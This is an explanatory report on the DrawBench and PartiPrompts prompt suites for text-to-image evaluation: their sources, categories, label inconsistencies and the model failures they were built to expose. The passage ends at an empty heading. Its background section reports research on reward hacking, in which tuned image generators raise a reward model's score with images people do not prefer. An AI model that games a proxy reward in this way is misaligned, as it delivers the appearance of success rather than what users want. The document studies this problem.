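# DrawBench and PartiPrompts: prompt suites for human evaluation of text-to-image models

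## Background: text-to-image models, how they were compared in 2022, and reward fine-tuning

DrawBench and PartiPrompts are prompt suites, which are fixed, published lists of text prompts. Both are in English and are used to compare text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. Two teams at Google published them in 2022, DrawBench in May with the model Imagen and PartiPrompts in June with the model Parti. DrawBench has 200 prompts and PartiPrompts has about 1,600. To compare two models, evaluators give both the same prompts and ask people which pictures are better.

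Researchers still run models on the two suites, but many developers now add a training stage that pushes a model towards images that a scoring program rates highly. This practice took hold about a year after the suites appeared.

### How a prompt becomes an image

Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced Imagen, a diffusion model, in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They added random noise to captioned images and trained a neural network to recover the originals, using the captions as a guide. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. Parti, which Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, instead generates an image as a sequence of 1,024 codes from a visual vocabulary of 8,192, picking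 them one at a time, much as a language model picks its next word.

Both procedures involve chance. The seed is the random starting point of a generation, and a new seed gives a new image for the same prompt. A model can therefore produce both good and poor images for any prompt, so it matters a good deal which ones people see. Yu and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and kept the one that a separate program ranked as the best match to the prompt. Saharia and colleagues showed random samples without any selection.

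People can judge a generated image on image fidelity, which is how good or realistic it looks apart from its prompt, and on image-text alignment, which is how well it shows what the prompt asks for. Improving one can worsen the other. Diffusion models have a setting, the guidance weight, that strengthens the prompt's influence on each step of generation. Saharia and colleagues found that raising it improved alignment but made images over-saturated and unnatural. They devised a partial remedy, but a single judgment of which image is better can still hide a gain in one quality and a loss in the other.

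Google trained Imagen on roughly 860 million image-text pairs, about 400 million from a public collection and the rest from internal data. A model trained on such pairs but not yet tuned on any reward is called a base model. Its training teaches it to produce images like those in the data, but doesn't measure whether a person would like the results.

### The standard test of early 2022

Before DrawBench and PartiPrompts, teams compared text-to-image models mainly on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short, human-written captions. Each team drew 30,000 captions from its validation set, generated an image for each caption, and computed automatic scores.

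The main score for image fidelity was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares two piles of images, one generated and one real. An image-recognition network, Inception v3, converts every image into a list of numbers (its features). The evaluator then summarises each pile by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features, treats each summary as a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, and calculates the distance between the two:

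FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Lower scores are better on this measure, and they were falling fast. OpenAI's GLIDE had scored 12.24, its successor DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, Imagen 7.27 and Parti 7.23.

The FID formula does not use the captions. Yu and colleagues report that 30,000 real photographs drawn at random from COCO's training set, without regard to any caption, get an FID of 2.47, much better (lower) than any model's. FID therefore does not measure alignment. It is also an imperfect measure of fidelity, and Saharia and colleagues warn that it does not fully match what people perceive as quality. For example, on a set of longer descriptions of COCO photographs, Parti scored 15.97, while XMC-GAN, an older model that, unlike Parti, had trained on those descriptions, scored 14.12. Yet when the Parti team compared the images side by side, they found Parti's much better in both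 realism and match to the text, and they warned against relying on FID alone.

The usual measure of alignment was CLIP score. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The score is the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the image's, normally the cosine of the angle between them, and higher is better. According to the Imagen paper, its known weakness is counting. If a prompt asks for three cats, an image with four may score about as well as an image with three.

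The Parti team used a different automatic test of alignment. A captioning program described each generated image, and standard measures of text similarity compared that description with the original prompt. The test can therefore assess only what the captioning program includes in its description.

### Why both teams found COCO captions too ordinary

COCO's captions were also too easy, so better scoring methods alone would not have solved the whole problem. Saharia and colleagues showed people images with 200 COCO captions and asked whether each caption described its image accurately, counting "yes" as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Imagen's images averaged 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9, a gap within the margin of error. When a model already matches the photographs that the captions were written for, the test can hardly show that another model is better. The team concluded that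 COCO's "limited spectrum of prompts" gave little insight into how models differ.

The Imagen team trained versions of the model with two different text encoders, the component that converts the prompt into numbers. One encoder was T5-XXL, a large language model trained on text alone, and the other was the text half of CLIP. On COCO, the two versions were level on FID and CLIP score. On DrawBench, human raters preferred the T5-XXL version's alignment in all 11 categories of prompt. The COCO test therefore missed a difference people could see, but the experiment does not show how much DrawBench's wording helped reveal it, because two other things also changed. Human raters replaced automatic scores, one of which came from CLIP itself, and the DrawBench comparison used larger models (1 billion parameters against 300 million) because the small ones handled the harder prompts so badly.

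Yu and colleagues made a similar complaint about the captions' content. COCO captions average 10.5 words and describe common scenes, such as "A bowl of broccoli and apples with a utensil." The longer descriptions used to compare Parti with XMC-GAN average 42.1 words but still describe ordinary photographs, whereas much of the appeal of a text-to-image model is that it can produce images nobody could have photographed.

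The Parti team tested this by comparing the model with a retrieval baseline, which searched about 4 billion training images and returned the one closest to the prompt. Raters judged Parti's image the better match in only 55.2% of comparisons on COCO captions, but in 75.9% on PartiPrompts. Search can find a suitable photograph of a bowl of broccoli, but it is not much help with "a toaster shaking hands with a microwave", one of the PartiPrompts.

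Both suites, then, are deliberately hard. Their authors chose prompts that would expose differences between the base models of 2022, or defeat them outright.

### Reward fine-tuning

A base model produces images like those in its training data, but developers usually want images that people prefer. Reward fine-tuning trains the model further towards that goal, normally in two stages.

The first stage turns human votes into a scoring program. People see two images for the same prompt and pick one. From many such votes a developer trains a reward model r(x, c), which takes an image x and a prompt c and returns a single number. The usual recipe, which Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, set out along with its drawbacks, is the Bradley–Terry model. It links scores to votes as follows:

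P(people prefer image A to image B) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, about 73% of votes for A when A's score is 1 higher, and about 88% when it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used about 5 million votes, collected over some 14 months on Arena, a platform where people compare models without knowing which is which.

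In the second stage, the developer tunes the generator so that its images score higher. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) aimed to maximise the expected reward, E[r(x, c)], over a chosen set of prompts and the images the model makes for them. They treated each denoising step as a decision. The model generates images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Current methods often reward each image according to how it compares with others made for the same prompt. Ban and colleagues, for example, did this with 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every training step.

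The reward can be any number that a program can compute from an image, not only one based on votes. Black and colleagues, for example, tuned a model to produce images that compress into small files.

Pursuing the score alone is risky. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, warned that a model may overfit to the reward and lose some of the skill it started with. Their answer, which many later methods share, was to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

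maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(tuned ‖ base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the tuned model produces the same images as the base model with the same probabilities, and it grows as the tuned model favours images that the base model would rarely make. For diffusion models, nobody can calculate it directly for the finished image, so Fan and colleagues summed the divergences at each denoising step, which gives an upper limit. The weight β controls how strongly training penalises the divergence. When β is zero, only the score counts, and when it is very high, the model barely changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, reported that a well-chosen penalty let them keep image quality and reach the same reward as without one, though training took longer.

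However, the penalty discourages all movement away from the base model, whether that movement makes the model better or worse.

### Reward overoptimisation

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as imperfect proxies for human judgment. Fine-tuning favours any image that scores well, even if people would not judge it to be good. Reward overoptimisation, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the reward score keeps rising while people judge the images to be no better, or worse.

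In an example from Kao and colleagues, the prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of tuning on HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences, the generator added a person to the image, and HPSv3 still gave it a high score. According to the researchers, reward models of this type tend to overvalue bright light, sharp detail and compositions centred on people, so an attractive image can score highly even when it doesn't match the prompt.

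The same pattern can appear across a whole training run. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev, a strong open model, using only the reward model they had built from Arena votes. The reward kept rising, but over 1,000 prompts the tuned model never won more than 50.7% of comparisons against its base model, and it got steadily worse at including what the prompts specified. When they used PickScore, a public reward model, instead, the tuned model was already behind its base at the first check. An AI model judged these comparisons, so they are only indirect evidence about people's judgments.

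But reward fine-tuning can also produce images that people prefer. The same team then added safeguards against known exploits and rewards for following the prompt, and entered the resulting version of FLUX.2-dev in Arena's live, blind human voting. It scored 69 Elo points higher than the base model, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons between the two.

Both outcomes began from the same base model, and in both the training was meant to satisfy human preferences. An evaluation of a tuned model has to distinguish between them, and the reward score cannot, because it rises in the bad case too. Researchers have used the 2022 suites instead. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran automatic quality scores on DrawBench prompts to look for signs of reward hacking. The question here is whether a prompt list written to rank base models can also show if reward fine-tuning made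 a model's images better for people.

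## DrawBench: where its 200 prompts came from and how they are sorted

Saharia and colleagues sorted DrawBench's 200 prompts into 11 categories, described each category in an appendix to their paper, and published all the prompts. They kept Imagen private, citing possible misuse and the social biases in its training data. Other researchers could therefore test their own models on the prompts but could not generate new Imagen images for comparison.

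### The eleven categories

The appendix explains what each category is for but not how many prompts it contains. The counts below come from a complete copy of the list on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

| Category | Prompts | What it tests, or where it came from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 25 | Giving each object the stated colour | "A blue colored dog." |
| Text | 21 | Writing quoted words in the picture | "A sign that says 'NeurIPS'." |
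| Descriptions | 20 | Working out an object from a description that never names it | "A mechanical or electrical device for measuring time." |
| Positional | 20 | Putting one object above, below or beside another | "A wine glass on top of a dog." |
| Counting | 19 | Drawing the right number of things | "Five cars on the street." |
| Conflicting | 10 | Combining things that don't normally go together | "A horse riding an astronaut." |
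| Misspellings | 10 | Coping with badly misspelled prompts | "Tcennis rpacket." |
| Rare Words | 7 | Knowing obscure words | "Octothorpe." |
| Reddit | 38 | Prompts from a Reddit forum about DALL-E 2 | "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." |
| DALL-E | 20 | Prompts from OpenAI's 2021 paper on the first DALL-E | "A cross-section view of a brain." |
| Marcus et al. | 10 | Prompts from a critique of DALL-E 2 | "A pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring." |

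The copy appears to be faithful. Jialuo21's *DrawBench*, a separate upload, also has 200 rows, and the 100 rows displayed in another Hugging Face copy match it in order and labels. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2023) used only the Colors, Conflicting, Counting, DALL-E, Marcus et al. and Positional categories and reported 104 prompts, the same total that the counts above give for those six. shunk031's *Dataset Card for DrawBench* lists the licence as unknown.

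Many of the 200 prompts are close variants of each other. The Colors category has five objects in three colours each, followed by five pairs of objects, such as "A green apple and a black backpack", each repeated with the colours swapped. The swap is useful because a model that has only learned that apples are often green can pass the first version but will fail on "A black apple and a green backpack". The Counting prompts cover one to five cars, one to five dogs, and every combination of one to three cats with one to three dogs. The Text prompts put seven phrases in three settings: on a storefront, on a sign, and in fireworks over New York. A model that can't spell "NeurIPS" will probably fail all three prompts that use it, so the 21 Text prompts are closer to seven separate tests.

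Colors, Counting, Positional and Text together supply 85 prompts, all of which follow templates. The first three categories name only objects from the 80 types that COCO's annotators labelled, and even use COCO's spelling of "hair drier". The team put these familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements, such as a wine glass on top of a dog, which is much harder to find in a photograph than either object alone.

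Five prompts in the Misspellings category are garbled names of objects, and the other five are garbled versions of prompts in the Descriptions category, including those for a cat and a piano. With the second five, an evaluator can compare the images a model produces from the original and misspelled prompts, which tests how the model handles misspellings more directly than the category's score alone.

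The Rare Words category is harder to interpret. A model can draw an octothorpe, which is the # sign, but "Matutinal" means "of the morning" and "Jentacular" means "relating to breakfast". Many pictures could illustrate either word, and a rater who does not know the word has no basis for choosing between the pictures.

### Where the prompts came from

Saharia and colleagues say they collected the DALL-E, Marcus et al. and Reddit prompts from elsewhere. These make up 68 of the 200, and all were first used with, or written about, image generators made by OpenAI, Google's main competitor in this field at the time. The team probably wrote most of the other 132. The phrases in the Text category, for example, include "Google Brain Toronto", the name of part of the team's laboratory. The Descriptions category is a likely exception, since its prompts read like dictionary definitions.

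The DALL-E prompts reflect the limitations of an older model. Six of them contain the same request twice, as in "A cube made of brick. A cube with the texture of brick." OpenAI's *DALL·E*, the post that introduced the model, reports that repeating a caption, sometimes in different words, made the results more consistent. OpenAI also found that the model easily confused the colours and positions of several objects, and that rewording a caption without changing its meaning could make every image wrong. The repetition was therefore a way of helping a 2021 model, but every later model tested on DrawBench is given the same repeated wording. Other prompts in the category follow the post's experiments with stacked objects, unusual viewpoints, and animals in several coloured garments.

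The critique behind the Marcus et al. category appeared in April 2022, a month before DrawBench. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote 14 captions to test where they suspected the model was weak, and generated ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one image that fully matched the request, but none produced ten matching images.

DrawBench includes ten of the 14 prompts from Marcus and colleagues, who had changed two of those ten in 2022 to work around OpenAI's rules for DALL-E 2. One originally had a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war. DALL-E 2 rejected it, probably because it contained the word "war", so in the final version the animals are "playing a game". The other describes a couple in evening wear who get caught in the rain. Marcus and colleagues made it an oil painting because OpenAI did not allow them to publish photographic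 images of people who might be recognisable. Every model tested on DrawBench now gets the changed versions.

The Reddit prompts are the largest and most varied group. They include jokes, named characters, art styles and camera instructions, often in the same sentence. Saharia and colleagues call these prompts challenging but do not explain how they chose them. People might post a prompt because the model handled it beautifully or because it failed in a funny way, so what this group tests depends on which kind was selected.

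### Why the team stopped at 200

DrawBench has only 200 prompts because people have to judge the images, and they can't reasonably judge as many as an automatic scorer can. Saharia and colleagues wanted a list that was comprehensive but "small enough that human evaluation remains feasible". Even at that size, they recruited 25 raters for each category, or 275 for the whole suite.

The case for a short list explains the total of 200 prompts but not how the team divided them among categories. If every prompt counts equally, the Reddit category contributes 19% of the overall result and Rare Words 3.5%, so Reddit counts more than five times as much.

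The division can affect which model looks better. According to *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), DrawBench and PartiPrompts showed that rankings can change substantially with the category of prompt an evaluator emphasises. ImagenHub, a project to standardise the comparison of image generators, changed the emphasis when it took seven DrawBench prompts from each category, including all of Rare Words, for its own list, *Text to Image* on Hugging Face. Reddit and Rare Words each make up 9% of these 77 prompts. If reward fine-tuning improved a model only on stylised, humorous scenes, its gain would look larger on the full DrawBench list than on ImagenHub's selection.

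### Labels that mix skills with sources

DrawBench's categories mix tasks, such as "Counting", with sources, such as "Reddit", where the team found some of the prompts. Yu and colleagues pointed this out when they introduced PartiPrompts, which gives each prompt two labels. Each DrawBench prompt has only one, so a prompt from Reddit that tests counting could go in either category.

The overlap between DrawBench's categories is a practical problem. For example, the Hugging Face copy labels the prompt "Hovering cow abducting aliens" as Conflicting, which fits because it reverses the usual story of aliens abducting a cow. But Saharia and colleagues' paper shows images for the same prompt as an example from the Reddit category. Both labels are reasonable, since Conflicting describes the prompt's difficulty and Reddit describes its origin.

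Moving this one prompt can noticeably change a small category's score. Suppose people prefer model A on six of the ten Conflicting prompts, including the cow prompt, for a score of 60%. If the cow prompt moves to Reddit, model A's Conflicting score drops to five out of nine, or 56%. The Reddit score would barely change because that category is much larger. A model that had won 19 of its 38 prompts would go from 50% to 51% by gaining the cow prompt as a win. Scores in small categories are also more exposed to chance variation between raters and between images.

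The labels also put prompts that test the same skill in different categories. The Counting prompts use one set of templates about cars, cats and dogs, but at least six prompts in other categories also depend on number, including the pear in seven pieces and three stacks of three objects. A developer who wants to know how well a model counts therefore has to look through the rest of the list as well. Similarly, "A small blue book sitting on a large red book" tests colour, size and position, but its result counts only towards the DALL-E score.

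A score for a source label has the opposite problem, because it combines too many skills. If a model does badly on the Reddit prompts, the cause might be that it can't imitate a Greek statue, show the Mona Lisa from behind, or lay out the screen of a phone app. A developer can't tell from the score alone which of these to fix.

Krojer and colleagues had the same difficulty when they selected categories for their study. They wanted prompts about spatial relations, combinations of objects, and attributes such as colour. Because they chose whole categories, they kept "A single clock is sitting on a table", from the DALL-E category, and lost "Greek statue of a man tripping over a cat", from the Reddit category, even though the second prompt better tests whether a model understands who is doing what to whom.

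Outside readers have also disagreed that DrawBench measures 11 different things. In *HRS-Bench*, Bakr, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced it to four skills: counting, composition, conflicting scenes and writing. That list has no obvious place for rare or misspelled words, so it is probably too short. But DrawBench does test fewer distinct abilities than it has categories, so a model's wins in nine of the 11 categories are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

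### Does the suite favour Imagen?

The Google Research team that wrote DrawBench was also promoting its own model, Imagen. The project's web page describes the use of a large language model to read prompts as the "key discovery" and advertises Imagen as "#1 in DrawBench". The team may, deliberately or not, have chosen prompts that favored this approach.

Four categories (Rare Words, Misspellings, Descriptions and Text), which hold 58 of the 200 prompts, or 29%, seem to favor Imagen. Its text encoder, T5-XXL, belongs to a family of language models trained on about 800 gigabytes of web text, which probably included many definitions, typing errors and obscure words. CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI's DALL-E 2 relied on in part, was trained on image captions instead. People who caption a photograph of a fire hydrant usually call it a hydrant, and are unlikely to write "A connection point by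 which firefighters can tap into a water supply", as the DrawBench prompt does.

The claim that these categories favoured Imagen is an inference from their content. Saharia and colleagues do not say that they chose them for this reason. The inference is most convincing for Descriptions, where the main task is to understand a sentence. It is weaker for Text, because T5 processes words in chunks of several letters and has to learn their spelling indirectly. Still, the team clearly liked requests for text, since its gallery of selected Imagen pictures includes the Toronto skyline with the Google Brain logo in fireworks, which closely resembles the skyline prompts in DrawBench. The paper does not show whether the team wrote those prompts before or after it saw that Imagen could handle them.

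DALL-E 2's known failures were arguably a fair target. According to Saharia and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that DALL-E 2 had trouble attaching colours to the right objects and producing coherent text. Marcus and colleagues, who had no stake in Imagen, found that DALL-E 2 also struggled with relationships between objects. Anyone who asks for a shop sign wants the right words on it, and a test that avoided the leading model's publicly known weaknesses would have favoured that model.

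The choice of Marcus prompts gives this reply some further support, because a team that wanted to embarrass DALL-E 2 would have kept the captions on which it failed completely. Two of the four captions left out of DrawBench, one about a ball on a pyramid and one about an old man talking to his parents, had produced no correct image in ten attempts. DrawBench includes the oil painting of the couple in the rain, which DALL-E 2 had got exactly right five times out of ten.

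The results do not suggest that the four suspect categories alone explain Imagen's success. Raters favoured Imagen over DALL-E 2 especially strongly in Text and Descriptions, but also in Colors, Positional and DALL-E, where the wording is mostly plain. Removing the 58 prompts would not reverse the raters' preference for T5-XXL over CLIP's encoder, which held in every category, but it could change the size of Imagen's overall lead over DALL-E 2, because that lead varied by category. The suite was probably somewhat favourable to Imagen, and this is more likely to distort an overall percentage than the separate category results.

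These prompts create a different problem when raters compare a reward-tuned model with its base model. Reward fine-tuning usually changes the image generator and leaves the text encoder unchanged, so both versions encode the prompt in the same way. If the encoder does not connect "Peristeronic" with pigeons, neither version is likely to draw one. Raters can then judge little except which picture looks nicer, which is the quality that reward tuning is most likely to improve.

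## PartiPrompts: 1,600 prompts with two labels each

PartiPrompts has about eight times as many prompts as DrawBench, each with two labels. The category is what the prompt is about, such as animals or vehicles, and the challenge is what makes it hard, such as counting or an unusual viewpoint. For example, a prompt for seven dogs around a poker table has the category Animals and the challenge Quantity.

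Yu and colleagues invented most of the prompts. They took about 7%, or roughly 114, from the papers on five earlier image generators: DALL-E, CogView, GLIDE, VQ-Diffusion and DALL-E 2. The share of borrowed prompts may be slightly higher, because one Animals prompt, in which a donkey plays tug-of-war against an octopus, closely resembles the caption that Marcus and colleagues had to reword for DALL-E 2. Their critique is not among the five papers.

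### Growing the cherry tree

Yu and colleagues developed many of their most elaborate prompts by trial and error. They tried an idea on Parti and looked at the images. If the images were good, they asked for more, and if not, they reworded the prompt and tried again. They call this "growing the cherry tree" because it produced the prompts from which they cherry-picked their best pictures. They accept that most users would write simpler prompts, but say that this process showed them where the model fails.

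Their worked example begins with two short prompts, one for a sloth and one for a van. Parti's pictures were still good when the team added details to each prompt, although one gave the sloth two books and an odd bow tie. With more detail, one sloth had two left arms, and a picture that should have shown both subjects had no van. The team then joined the two full descriptions, and the worst result was "a confused mess". When they specified that the sloth stood a few feet in front of the van, the pictures looked like cartoons, and a cityscape meant for the side of the van appeared behind it. Replacing the cityscape with painted flowers produced a convincing photograph. In another attempt, they moved the van to the start of the prompt, and the sloth's quarterstaff was missing from the picture.

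This way of working could bias the suite in either direction, since prompts that the team lengthened until Parti failed are unusually hard for the model, and prompts that the team reworded until Parti succeeded are unusually easy. The suite does include some of the prompts behind the team's selected pictures, such as one for a raccoon in a top hat painted in the style of van Gogh. The team also found that Parti often produced cartoons unless the prompt included "photo" or "photograph", which may explain some of the suite's wording, such as "A photo of a hamburger fighting a hot dog in a boxing ring."

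The effect on the whole suite is probably small, since many of the prompts are only a few words long. It also matters less when raters compare a base model other than Parti with its reward-tuned version, because neither version benefits from wording that suits Parti.

### The released file

Yu and colleagues give the number of prompts as 1,600 in some places and "over 1600" in others, and Google Research gives it as "1600+" on the project's web page. The exact number appears to be 1,632. A copy on Hugging Face, *parti-prompts* (2022), fills 16 pages of 100 prompts and a final page of 32. A user uploaded it on 22 June 2022, the month of Parti's release, so the extra 32 are unlikely to be later additions. *partiprompts_realvisxl4*, a set of images that another Hugging Face user generated from the list, also has about 1,630 rows.

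The file has four columns: Prompt, Category, Challenge and Note. The prompts range in length from one character ("0") to 389, about the length of the team's 67-word description of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Note column is mostly empty, but some notes give the reason for a prompt, such as "Physics concepts", and others name the generator whose paper it came from, such as GLIDE.

As in DrawBench, many prompts are variations on a theme. The words "KEEP OFF THE GRASS" appear alone, on a brick wall, on a sticker and on a sign beside a lawn, and a family of four poses in front of a house, at the Grand Canyon, at Mount Rushmore and on the moon. *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (2024) describes a study of how people judge generated images. The study kept one randomly chosen prompt from each group of similar ones, such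 as those for a giant cobra made from corn, sushi, pancake or salad. This removed 294 prompts, or 18% of the list, and left 1,338.

### The twelve categories

Yu and colleagues define each category in a sentence. The definitions below are shortened.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Abstract concepts, including single words and simple numbers | "infinity" |
| Animals | Animals are the main participants | "Four cats surrounding a dog" |
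| Artifacts | Usually simple objects that people have made or modified, such as tools and ornaments | "a hammer on a table" |
| Arts | Existing paintings, or new images in the form of a painting | "a painting of a fox in the style of starry night" |
| Food & Beverage | Things that people and other animals eat or drink | "A bowl of Pho" |
| Illustrations | Particular kinds of graphic, including geometrical shapes, diagrams and symbols | "concentric circles" |
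| Indoor Scenes | Objects and participants indoors | "a kitchen with a large refrigerator" |
| Outdoor Scenes | Objects and participants outdoors | "a volcano exploding next to a marina" |
| People | Human beings are the main participants, but not specific individuals, living or dead | "a cricketer standing next to a wicket" |
| Produce & Plants | Plants and their products, such as fruit, vegetables and seeds | "a banana without its peel" |
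| Vehicles | Man-made devices for transport | "a hot air balloon" |
| World Knowledge | Objects and places that exist in the real world | "snow covering the Great Pyramid" |

### The eleven challenges and three tiers

The team also grouped the challenges into three tiers of difficulty, each with about a third of the prompts.

| Tier | Challenge | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Basic | A single subject or concept with little or no detail | "a snail" |
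| Standard | Simple Detail | Only simple or high-level details | "a tiger in a forest" |
| Intermediate | Fine-grained Detail | Very detailed attributes or actions | "a tuba with red flowers protruding from its bell" |
| Intermediate | Style & Format | The visual manner in which to show the subject | "a horse in a field in Minecraft style" |
| Challenging | Complex | Many fine-grained, interacting details, or relationships between several participants | The 67-word description of *The Starry Night* |
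| Challenging | Imagination | Participants or interactions unlikely in the modern world | "a four-eyed horse" |
| Challenging | Linguistic Structures | Long or abstract words, complex grammar or ambiguous meaning | "The horse raced past the barn fell" |
| Challenging | Perspective | A particular viewpoint or position of the subject | "the back of a violin" |
| Challenging | Properties & Positioning | Giving the right properties to the right objects, or arranging objects in space | "a green pepper to the left of a red pepper" |
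| Challenging | Quantity | A particular number of things | "ten red apples" |
| Challenging | Writing & Symbols | Accurate words or symbols within the scene | "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it" |

The horse prompt is grammatical, though most readers stumble over it. It means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell down. The same challenge has two prompts in which a dog chases a cat up a tree. In one, "it" waited at the top, so "it" must be the cat, and in the other "it" waited at the bottom, so "it" must be the dog. A model can place the animals correctly only if it links the pronoun to the right one.

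The tiers are based on the challenge labels, not on how often models fail, so they are a poor guide to how hard a single prompt is. "Two cats" is Challenging because its label is Quantity, while "meaning of life" is Standard because its label is Basic. The team evidently knew that short prompts could be hard, because it annotated "0", "42" and "300", all labeled Basic, with "Simple numbers but challenging". A tuned model that improved only on the Standard tier may therefore have improved on some hard prompts too.

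The two labels also overlap more than they appear to, and for Abstract prompts the challenge label adds almost no information to the category. Yu and colleagues count 46 Abstract prompts in their analysis, and 45 of the first 100 prompts in the Hugging Face copy are labeled both Abstract and Basic.

### Choosing one label of each kind

Many prompts fit several categories and several challenges, but the team picked one of each by hand to keep the analysis simple. When more than one category fits, the People category always takes priority, so that researchers who study bias can easily include or exclude prompts about people. Prompts with a proper noun, such as "a painting of street in Paris", usually go in World Knowledge. A category with few prompts, such as Arts, takes priority over one with many, such as Animals.

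The prompt "a family of four posing at the Grand Canyon" is in the People category because it includes a family, even though the scene is outdoors and the proper noun "Grand Canyon" suggests World Knowledge. Its challenge is Quantity because the picture needs four people. A prompt that names a famous place but includes no people goes under World Knowledge, which is where Hugging Face lists "Times Square with thousands of dogs running around".

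The rules leave the category of the raccoon in the style of van Gogh unclear. Yu and colleagues put it in Arts because Arts is a smaller category than Animals. But van Gogh's name is a proper noun, and they moved the Paris painting from Arts to World Knowledge because its prompt contained one. They may have treated the two differently because Paris is the subject of its picture, while van Gogh's name only specifies a style. That would be a sensible distinction, but they don't state it.

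Other labels conflict with the definitions. The People category is supposed to exclude specific individuals, yet it includes "Salvador Dalí" and "the Beatles crossing Abbey road". World Knowledge is for things that exist in the real world, yet on Hugging Face it includes "Gandalf saying you shall not pass", while "a witch riding a broom" is under People. Removing the People category therefore doesn't remove every prompt with a human figure. The word "START" in chalk on a sidewalk is an Outdoor Scene, but the same word on a street surface is an Illustration.

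Yu and colleagues give no comparable rules for choosing the challenge. Inconsistencies matter more here because evaluators use these labels to find out what a model is bad at. "A wooden post with a blue '5' painted on top" is a Writing & Symbols prompt, but a version that adds a sidewalk next to the post is labelled Fine-grained Detail, although the model still has to draw the 5. Writing & Symbols also includes "a wooden post in front of a patch of tall grass", which involves no writing and probably belongs with the plainer prompts. Quantity includes "bottles" and "a pile of toy cars", for which no number of objects is clearly wrong.

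A few prompts contain mistakes that make them hard to score. One describes a T-shirt with the misspelled slogan "Archaelogy Rocks!" If a model corrects the spelling, the image doesn't match the prompt exactly but is probably what the user wanted, so raters could reasonably disagree about how to score it.

The team does not report how many people chose the labels or how often they agreed, and the annotation sections of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PartiPrompts (P2)* are blank. The labels are useful for sorting a long list of prompts, but anyone who bases a finding on a label should read the prompts with that label.

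### The failures that the prompts were meant to cause

Yu and colleagues grouped Parti's errors under 19 headings. They deliberately chose bad images as examples, often ones that their ranking program had placed low, and the model also produced good images for many of the same prompts.

In several of the failures, Parti mixes up objects. In colour bleeding, the colour given for one object spreads to another whose colour the prompt leaves open. For example, a statue in a yellow T-shirt also gets a yellow crown. In feature blending, similar objects merge. Parti put tennis-ball fuzz on baseballs and fused the Great Pyramid with Mount Everest. It had particular trouble with two animals, each with its own markings. In crowded scenes, it also left objects out, drew them twice, put them in the wrong place or added things that weren't in the prompt.

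Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind. When the team asked for ten red apples, the eight top-ranked images in one batch showed 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. Parti failed almost every time a prompt specified numbers for two kinds of object. It often placed objects above or below each other correctly, but left and right were usually random. The Quantity prompt "Two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls" combines several of these problems.

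Parti also handled negation poorly. When a prompt described a plate with no bananas and a glass without orange juice, Parti tended to include both bananas and juice. The team found some images without bananas, but the program meant to pick the best match had ranked them very low, which made the error worse. A reward model with the same weakness could pass it on to a generator during fine-tuning.

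Words in Parti's images often had a few wrong letters, and the errors increased as the scene became more complicated. Parti sometimes drew an object instead of writing the requested text, such as an airplane on a wall instead of the words "Fly an airplane". It also made the opposite mistake, writing "Space shuttle" on a T-shirt instead of drawing the shuttle. For an abstract prompt such as "How to succeed in life", it might print the prompt as the title of a book.

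Some mistakes came from strong associations in the training data. When a prompt described a soccer ball "flying over a bat", Parti drew baseball bats. It also associated astronauts with riding horses so strongly that it did not put the horse on top until the team replaced "riding" with "sitting on an astronaut's shoulders". DrawBench uses the harder wording, "A horse riding an astronaut". When a prompt named the Great Pyramid, which is Khufu's, Parti drew the pyramid of Khafre, a mistake people often make too.

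The remaining headings include pictures cropped too tightly, drawings that turn into solid objects halfway up, impossible scenes, visual tricks such as a bear emerging from a puzzle, and styles that the model copied only superficially. Some animals also made poor substitutes for people. When asked for van Gogh's style, the largest Parti model produced mostly versions of *The Starry Night*, while a smaller model gave more varied results. Raters who see one image per prompt would be unlikely to notice this lack of variety.

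The Parti team says PartiPrompts is "intentionally crafted to induce many of these error types," so a model's failure rate on the suite does not estimate how often it will fail ordinary users. The listed errors are also the ones Parti made in 2022, and a model built or tuned differently may have faults the team had no reason to look for.

The challenge labels Quantity and Writing & Symbols correspond closely to counting and text errors, but negation and the confusion of drawn and solid objects have no labels of their own. To test a model on either, an evaluator has to search the prompts by hand.

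### Two labels compared with DrawBench's one

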